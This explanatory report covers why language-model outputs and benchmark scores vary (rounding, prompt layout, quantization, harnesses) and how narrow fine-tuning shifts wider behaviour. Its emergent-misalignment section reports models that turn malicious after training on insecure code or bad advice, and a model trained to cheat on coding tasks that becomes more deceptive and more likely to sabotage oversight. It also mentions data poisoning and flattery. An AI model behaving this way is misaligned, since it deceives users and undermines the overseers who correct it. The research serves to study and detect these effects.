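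At temperature 0, a slight shift in the probabilities matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded such a case. In one run, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first answer continued with "know" and the second with "have", and from then on the model was working from two different texts. (Anthropic's compiler bug was more serious, because it could drop the most likely token even when no other came close.)

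Longer answers are more likely to diverge because they have more tokens at which a small disturbance can change the model's choice. Suppose the chance of a change is 0.1% at each token. A 1,000-token answer would then stay the same with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of such answers would diverge. About 10% of 100-token answers would diverge, and over 99% of 5,000-token answers. In reality, most of the risk is concentrated at tokens where the top choices are nearly tied.

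An answer that diverges can be just as good, since it may make the same point in other words or solve a problem by another valid route. Yuan and colleagues ran a small DeepSeek reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, on the 500 mathematics problems of MATH500. They used 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The text diverged on over 90% of the problems, but the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the 12 set-ups was only about 1 percentage point.

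### Prompt formats and the marking of answers

A prompt's layout can also affect accuracy, even when its meaning stays the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks: the capitalisation of labels such as "Passage", the punctuation and spacing after them, and the numbering style of the options. They tried ten layouts for each task and measured the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy. The median gap was 7.5 points. The largest gap in the study was 76 points, for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights.

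A layout that suited one model often did not suit another. If one of two Llama 2 models was at least 2 points ahead with one layout, there was a 14% chance that it would be at least 2 points behind with a different one. A tester who used only one layout could therefore unintentionally influence which model looked better.

Sclar and colleagues mostly scored the models by checking which of the permitted answers had the highest probability, without looking at a full reply. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that such rigid scoring causes much of the apparent sensitivity. For example, a model may be about to reply, correctly, "The correct option is B", but a scorer that compares only the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token may mark it wrong.

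Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded templates. One benchmark was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. Google's Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% on it under the probability method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model read Gemma's replies and judged whether they matched the right answer, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. The average correlation between the templates' rankings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. (The paper also says that Gemma's accuracy varied by 17 points under the judge. That is impossible with 12 templates and such a small standard deviation, so 1.7 points is more likely.)

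On the MATH benchmark, a program that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions gave scores about as stable as the judge's. This supports the view that the rigid marking caused the instability.

But results on individual questions were less stable than the averages. People checked answers to 300 questions, each answered by one model under all 12 templates. They judged the answers to be either all correct or all incorrect for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% of those from GPQA, the science test. Hua and colleagues take this as more evidence that wording has little effect. It also means that the answers to about a quarter of the questions changed between right and wrong at least once.

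If each of the twelve templates had an independent 2.6% chance of changing a question's result, 73% of the questions would keep the same result under all twelve. A single rewording may therefore change few results, but someone who asks a question only once cannot tell whether the answer depends on the wording.

Rigid marking may explain less of the 2023 results, because Sclar and colleagues' prompts included solved examples that showed the models what form the answer should take. Hua and colleagues did not rerun those tasks.

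### Typos and paraphrases in newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since superseded. It made four kinds of change to the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many points scores fell under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Extra symbols or blank lines around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
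|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5, while damaged words lowered every model's score by several points. The test disadvantaged the models by requiring them to reply with the letter of an option and by running GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Choosing the most harmful change after running each one only once also exaggerates the losses, since some of the lowest scores will be low by chance. But reasoning does not seem to solve the problem. When Claude wrote out its reasoning, its average loss from typos, missing words and extra spaces fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

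The paper claims that changes to prompts account for up to half of a model's "performance variance", a claim that is easy to misread. For each question, the variance due to prompts is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of prompt versions the model answers correctly. This variance is 0 if the model is always right or always wrong, and 0.25 if it is right half the time.

Suppose a model always gets 90 of 100 questions right and gets each of the other 10 right with half the prompts. Its average score is 95%, so the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The prompts account for 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, which is 53% of the total, even though changing the prompt affects only 10 of the questions.

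Rewording also had little effect in a test of models' choices instead of their accuracy. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used one model to rewrite questions from a benchmark on protective decisions and two other models to check the rewrites. Four models showed no statistically reliable shift in their choices on the 262 rewrites that passed. The researchers caution that other rewordings might have an effect.

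The dispute is partly settled. Rigid marking exaggerated some of the large gaps, and with fairer marking a sensible rewording usually changes the average score very little. Individual answers still change, and typos still hurt performance. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still calls prompt sensitivity "well-documented", but one of its most striking examples, a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts, comes from Llama 2. None of these studies measured accuracy in the leading models of autumn 2026 at full reasoning effort, so it is unclear how much of the problem they still have.

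The changes in all these experiments were meant to preserve the meaning of the prompt. Anthropic's length limit in Claude Code changed the instruction itself, so it could affect the model's work more directly.

### Why identical requests get different answers

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. In 2025, engineers at Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. They traced the variation to the server's batch size.

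The numbers vary because the batch of requests changes with the server's load. Many programmers blamed the chips, whose cores work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. The engineers showed that this was not the cause, since a server gets exactly the same numbers when it runs exactly the same batch again.

Batch size matters because it affects the order in which a chip adds numbers. Much of a model's arithmetic consists of adding long lists of numbers. With a large batch, the software can give each core whole lists to add. With a small batch, that would leave some cores with nothing to do, so the software splits each list among several cores and then adds their subtotals.

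Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, to show how the order of addition affects rounding. Just above 1, the numbers this format can represent are about 0.0078 apart.

- If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- If it starts with 1 + 0.0016, the result rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

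Thinking Machines Lab's engineers removed the variation by making the software divide the lists the same way whatever the batch size. Their first version increased the time for a test job from 26 seconds to 55, and improving one part cut this to 42. They had not put much effort into making it faster. The fix also works only among chips of the same type, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), which proposes a method that gives identical results on different types.

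Rounding can disrupt training too. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the answers and another adjusts the weights, and the two may round differently. In one of the engineers' experiments, the reward collapsed partway through training when they left this mismatch uncorrected. Training ran smoothly when they either applied a statistical correction or made both programs produce identical numbers.

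### How much the variation affects a score

The effect of rounding on a benchmark score depends heavily on the number of questions. For the DeepSeek model that Yuan and colleagues tested, the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups was 1.0 points on MATH500 but 9.2 points on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. A standard deviation of 9.2 points means that the best and worst set-ups on AIME differed by at least six problems, or 20 points. The abstract's figure of "up to 9% variation in accuracy" understates this gap.

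The hardware affected which answer the model gave on a particular attempt, but had little effect on how often it was right. When the researchers randomly sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem and averaged the results, the standard deviation across six set-ups was 0.4 points.

Yuan and colleagues also removed most of the variation by doing the arithmetic in 32 bits. Only 2.2% of the answers on MATH500 diverged, but 32-bit arithmetic takes about twice the memory and time of bfloat16. As a compromise, they stored the weights in 16 bits and converted them to 32 bits for each calculation. This needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit arithmetic, and fewer than 3.4% of the answers diverged.

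Reusing stored calculations for text that the model has already processed, another way to save time on a server, can also change answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compared answers from reused calculations with answers from fresh ones. On 20 problems, only one of the two answers was right. The reused calculations gave the right answer on 13 of these problems and the fresh ones on 7, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 26% of the time.

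The researchers had at first found about four times as many such changes. Their marking program accepted only the format specified in the prompt, so it rejected 13% to 37% of the fresh answers for their format alone. Rigid marking can therefore exaggerate the effects of both prompts and serving software.

### Lower precision, similar scores and different answers

Quantization deliberately reduces the precision of a model's numbers. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, but 8 or 4 bits take less memory and let the model run on cheaper hardware. Chauvin and colleagues point out that some providers might quantize models to save money without telling users.

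In 2024, Dutta and colleagues introduced the flip rate to measure the effects of such compression. Like churn, it counts answers that change between right and wrong in either direction. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports that Dutta's team measured it on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, among other benchmarks. According to *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), they showed that two models can be equally accurate even when many answers flip between them.

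*Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) finds the same pattern in more recent models. These are its results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights:

| Version | Memory | Accuracy | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 14.8 GB | 77.3% | – |
| 8 bits | 8.3 GB | 77.1% | 1.1% |
| 6 bits | 6.6 GB | 77.7% | 1.6% |
| 4 bits, mixed precision | 5.2 GB | 77.1% | 2.7% |
| 4 bits, uniform precision | 4.9 GB | 77.2% | 4.1% |
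| 2 bits, mixed precision | 3.6 GB | 74.6% | 10.7% |

The uniform 4-bit version used a third of the original's memory and scored only 0.1 points lower. If the flips include changes in both directions, as in Dutta's measure, about 2.1% of the answers went from right to wrong and about 2.0% from wrong to right. The uniform version had 1.5 times as many flips as the mixed 4-bit version, although its accuracy was slightly higher. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer the mixed version, which preserved more of the original's answers.

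*Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found only small drops in accuracy when it tested five models on four benchmarks. The largest drop at any precision was 3.1 points. The paper notes that the versions' margins of error all overlapped, so a standard evaluation would not have flagged any of the models. But a paired test can detect a loss even when margins of error overlap, as Kübler and colleagues' test did with a drop of only 0.79 points.

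Quantization seems to change mainly the answers the model was already unsure about, which is to be expected if near ties are the cause. *One Model, Two Precisions* builds on this by treating disagreement between two quantized copies as a possible sign that an answer is wrong.

The number of flips for a whole model is harder to predict. *Sirius-Tiamat* cites a study of 19 language models in which the flip rate was close to the total variation between the original and compressed versions. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each possible answer. The figures in *Accuracy is Not Enough* do not fit this pattern, because the uniform 4-bit versions of Llama and Mistral both had 4.08% flips but total variations of 0.215 and 0.030 respectively. The studies may have counted flips differently, since an answer can change from one wrong option to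 another without affecting accuracy.

Some answers would have changed even without quantization, because restarting a server or changing the batch size can also alter them. *Exact on Paper* (2026) describes a method by Blagojevich and Sunderland that first measures this background variation and then counts only the excess as an effect of quantization.

### One model, two harnesses

The harness can affect a score far more than rounding usually does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested the model in two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

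The weights and the games were the same, but the harnesses differed in what the model could retain. In the Standard harness, Astra could keep information only by writing it in visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness used two features that OpenAI designed for its models. One preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. The other, called compaction, shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue without losing its earlier work.

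| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When both harnesses were run at maximum effort, Astra scored 35.9 points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none with the Provider Adapter. Even at the lowest effort setting, Astra did better with the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The test at maximum effort also cost less with the Provider Adapter, at about $17,300 compared with $26,100.

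OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the then-official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, much as a bug in Claude Code had done that spring. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model had access to its recent moves and brief notes, but had to work out the game again at each turn.

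With retained reasoning and compaction, the score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra later showed an even larger gap. OpenAI reported one score for the two features together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

ARC Prize says the Standard harness compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model can do with the tools its own developer made for it. For a programmer choosing a model, the more useful score is the one from the harness closer to their own software. The model that scored 99.9% may perform much worse in a product that discards its reasoning between requests.

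Comparisons between models become misleading when the harness changes too. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in a different harness, the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. When both models used the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. A harness change could also create a false regression. If a company moved Astra from the Provider Adapter to the Standard harness at maximum effort, its score would fall by 36 points without any change to the model.

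## Experiments in which narrow training changes wider behaviour

Training a model on one narrow task changes its weights, which can alter its answers on other tasks, sometimes in ways with no obvious connection to the training.

### Why training on one answer moves others

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt. When training adjusts them to make one answer more likely, it also affects any other answer that depends on them.

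Suppose a tiny model can only output yes or no. It adds up weights to get a score *z*, and outputs yes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). For the question "Is my essay ready to hand in?" the score is *s* + *a*, and for "Is my business plan ready for investors?" it is *s* + *b*. The shared weight *s* might represent a general tendency to encourage people. The score for a third question, "Is 91 a prime number?", depends only on a separate weight *c*. All the weights start at 0, so the answer to each question is yes half the time.

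A developer now trains the model to say yes to the essay question. Each step raises *s* and *a* by the learning rate times the gap between 1 and the current probability of yes. With a learning rate of 1, the first step adds 0.5 to both weights.

| Question | Chance of "yes" before | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay (trained) | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| Business plan | 50% | 62% | 82% |
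| Prime number | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model has become much more encouraging about business plans, although the developer never trained it on one. If the business question had used *s* with a minus sign, the chance of the model saying yes would have fallen to 38% after the first step.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives a general version of this calculation. After one small training step on one input, the log probabilities for another input change by approximately −η*AKG*, where η is the learning rate and

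- *G* is the model's current prediction on the training example minus the right answer,
- *K* measures how far the two inputs' scores depend on the same weights, and
- *A* adjusts the result for the second input's current probabilities, which must still add up to 1.

In the example, *G* is −0.5, and *K* is 1 for the essay and the business plan because they share one weight. The business plan's score therefore rises by 0.5.

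Ren illustrates the formula with a network that recognises handwritten digits. One training step on a picture of a 4 also made the network more likely to label a 9 as a 4, but had almost no effect on how it labelled a 0. The pattern of which digits influenced each other most stayed fairly stable through most of the training, so small side effects could build up. These effects faded as the network approached its final state. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found similar stability when fine-tuning language models.

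Language models are harder to analyse because their answers consist of many tokens. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, applies the formula only to the first token.

Training a model away from a bad answer can have side effects too. One common method teaches the model to prefer one answer in a pair to the other, but Ren's thesis describes cases in which both answers became less likely. In reinforcement learning, penalising a wrong answer can also penalise its correct parts.

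A developer who has the weights can therefore estimate how one training step will change the model's response to any particular prompt. Predicting the effects of a whole update is much harder, because the approximation gets worse over many steps and the developer has to know which prompts to check.

### From insecure code to malicious advice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

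Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions and three kinds of answer: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind.

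The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. When one trained on bad car advice was asked for ten ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The copies trained on correct answers did not become broadly misaligned, which rules out the subject matter and the fine-tuning itself as causes.

The researchers tested each model with 44 questions and had another model grade the answers. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. A wish for more power did not count. They also read samples of the high-scoring answers to check the grader.

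Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. The grading may partly explain this, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the grader classed as incoherent. Insecure code caused less misalignment than bad advice, perhaps because the researchers generated the code examples differently and because models trained on code often replied with more code.

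### Other models and other kinds of training

The effect can occur in small models and after small changes to a model's weights. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which Turner and colleagues produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. In models with 14 billion weights, up to 40% of answers were misaligned while 99% remained coherent. Turner's team also produced the effect with a very small LoRA adapter applied to a single part of the model.

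Safety training gave GPT-4o little protection against fine-tuning on wrong answers. After the fine-tuning, the ordinary version was about as misaligned as one that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

Reinforcement learning produced the effect too when Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. This is a stronger test in one respect, because the model received only a score, with no malicious text to copy. Here safety training did seem to help, since the version without it became substantially more misaligned.

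Less artificial training had weaker effects. A model trained to cheat on real programming tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Training on ordinary text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

The proportion of bad data also mattered. With 6,000 training examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code it took 75%. Wang and colleagues warn that even "relatively low amounts of incorrect data" may cause the problem, though 25% is a large share to get wrong by accident. Deliberate sabotage may need much less bad data, and they cite earlier research in which small amounts of poisoned data changed a model's behaviour.

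### Personas inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each list as a combination of a few patterns from a collection of 2.1 million. Each pattern corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, and researchers can try to work out its meaning from the texts in which it is strongest.

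The search had four steps:

1. Run the original and the misaligned model on the same questions and find the 1,000 directions whose activity increased most.
2. Add each direction to the original model's activations and see whether its answers become misaligned, a technique called steering.
3. Subtract the direction from the misaligned models' activations and see whether their behaviour improves.
4. Read the texts that activate the direction most strongly.

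Ten directions stood out. The one with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's safety rules by asking it to play a role. Several others involved sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A character who gives bad advice about cars is also likely to recommend crime, so a model that fits the new training examples by making that character more prominent will also show more of the character's other behaviour. The character would then correspond to the shared weight in the essay example.

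The steering results support this explanation, because changing the direction changed the behaviour without any further training. Some of the reasoning models' written thoughts also referred to a "bad boy" persona, which fits the explanation. But a single persona does not explain everything, because no direction by itself matched the full behaviour of any fine-tuned model. For example, steering with the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a satire direction did produce factual errors.

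*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar directions in four models with public weights. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened directions related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with a single direction made as many as 62% of a normal model's answers misaligned, and could return a misaligned model almost to normal.

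Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text related to these directions and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful actions. This fits the idea that models learn the personas from ordinary writing, but it does not prove that a model learned a persona from those particular documents.

### Predicting and reversing the shift

The toxic persona direction separated OpenAI's misaligned models from its normal ones without error. However, the researchers had chosen this direction by studying several of the same misaligned models, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would detect a new problem.

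Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona direction became noticeably more active, but the models' misalignment score was still 0%. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning, because misalignment did appear when they increased the share of bad data. But a developer who rejected every model in which this direction was more active would also reject some that show no misalignment on the test.

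The direction was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat at programming, a model the main test had missed. This suggests that a direction found by studying one problem can help detect a related problem.

It is less clear whether the method would find a problem nobody has thought of. Wang and colleagues tried the first step without their misalignment questions, using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and three sarcastic personas were still among the 100 directions that increased most, so someone reading the list might have noticed them. But researchers still need questions that reveal a harm before they can confirm that a direction causes it.

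Reversing the shift was easy. The team took a model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on secure code. After 35 small steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, and that remainder was one ambiguous case. Correct health advice worked nearly as well and left 0.5%. (The paper puts the number of secure code examples at 120, though 35 steps of four examples would be 140.)

After 180 steps of retraining, some bad behaviours had still not returned to their original levels on a wider set of tests. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on a different subject seems to have suppressed the wider bad behaviour better than it suppressed the writing of insecure code.

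### How much a model forgets

Narrow training can also make a model worse at things it used to do well, even if it does not become malicious. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. How much a model forgets depends heavily on whether it learns by imitating a fixed set of answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning.

Chen, Razin and colleagues at Princeton compared supervised training with reinforcement learning in *Retaining by Doing* (2025). They trained each Llama or Qwen model on one of three tasks, then tested it on the other two, as well as on harder mathematics and two sets of safety questions. The supervised models learned to imitate correct answers from a larger Llama model, while reinforcement learning gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the changes in percentage points for the two larger models.

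| Model and training task | Supervised: trained task | Supervised: other tasks | Reinforcement: trained task | Reinforcement: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
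| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved instruction-following more, but it damaged other abilities in every case. The most extreme result came from a separate conversation test in which a grader compared Llama's replies with GPT-4's. The grader preferred Llama's replies 41.6% of the time before training, 0% after supervised training on arithmetic puzzles, and 42% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles.

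This kind of forgetting may not be permanent. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which a little retraining or a carefully chosen prompt restored abilities that a model seemed to have lost. A score of 0% in conversation may therefore mean that the model has stopped using an ability it still has.

The advantage of reinforcement learning seems to come from training on the model's own current answers. In most of Chen and colleagues' tests, removing the usual penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference. Supervised training on answers the model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting, but the model forgot much less when it wrote new answers before each pass through the data.

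### Does distance from the old model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, and proposed a simple way to predict how much. They measured how far the new model's answers had moved from the old model's on the task being trained. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p_old × ln(p_old / p_new)

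The sum covers all possible answers, and a value of 0 means that the two models have the same probabilities.

Models can be equally accurate and still differ greatly in KL divergence. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers and one wrong one:

| | First good answer | Second good answer | Wrong answer | KL from old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| New model A | 74.25% | 24.75% | 1% | 0.43 |
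| New model B | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

Both new models are right 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning tends to produce something like A, because it strengthens good answers the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning can produce B if the person or model that wrote the examples happened to prefer the second answer.

Shenfeld and colleagues first tested the idea on a small network that labelled pictures of digits and clothes. They retrained it on a digit task in which any even label was correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, then measured how much it had forgotten about clothes. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across hundreds of training runs, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58%.

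The researchers then calculated which correct labels would move the network least from its old answers. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that forgetting depends on the answers the model learns to give, and that reinforcement learning itself offers no special protection.

The team trained dozens of versions of a Qwen language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science or tool use, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. KL divergence from the old model to the new one explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The team also offers a proof that reinforcement learning finds the accurate solution closest to the old model, but the proof relies on conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. The proof also uses KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the new model to the old, which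 gives a different number.

Chen and colleagues dispute how reliably KL divergence predicts forgetting. Across their tasks, with two small models and three training methods, the correlation was only 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. They conclude that a larger divergence does not necessarily mean more forgetting.

Part of the disagreement comes from combining different tasks. The average KL divergence in Chen and colleagues' experiments was about 17 for general knowledge, 32 for following instructions and 650 for arithmetic puzzles. One Llama model reached a divergence of 71 on the puzzles without its average performance on other tasks falling, while a Qwen model lost 14 points after a divergence of 3 on general knowledge. Within each task, the published figures give correlations of 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for the other two, though each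 is based on only six results.

Even within a task, divergence mostly distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised training. Chen and colleagues ran six comparisons between supervised training on the model's own earlier answers and supervised training on a larger model's answers. In four of the six, the version with the larger divergence forgot less, the reverse of the expected pattern. They estimated divergence from only 100 examples, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

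KL divergence therefore looks useful for choosing between training runs on the same task, especially when they use different methods. Neither study supports a single KL limit that would be safe for every task. KL divergence indicates only how much a model may forget in total, so a developer would still need tests to find which abilities had declined.

### From laboratory training to commercial updates

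The misalignment experiments used commercial models, but the training was short and focused on one subject. A commercial update normally includes many kinds of data, and the mixture experiments suggest that good examples would dilute a small number of bad ones. Later training could also reverse some of the damage, as it did with secure code. A developer is therefore unlikely to produce a malicious chatbot by accidentally including a few thousand bad answers early in a large update. Mistakes in the data used near the end are harder to correct because less training follows, and Wang and colleagues advise developers to check the data from that stage first.

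Smaller changes in manner are more likely to survive, particularly if training keeps rewarding them. For example, the goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models spread well beyond the personality setting for which OpenAI had rewarded them. No experiment has shown that a persona direction caused that habit or GPT-4o's flattery.

The research on forgetting is further from commercial practice. Chen and colleagues' largest model had 8 billion weights, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know whether their result holds for leading models. Sheng and Lu point out that both teams studied controlled fine-tuning instead of real updates. Both teams used rewards that marked an answer right or wrong, whereas OpenAI's rewards for GPT-4o included users' ratings. Reinforcement learning may preserve a model's old abilities while teaching it to please people too much.

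Faults that appear only when several changes are combined, as may have happened with GPT-4o, are the hardest to reproduce in a laboratory. Ten proposed changes give 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, each of which would need its own training run.
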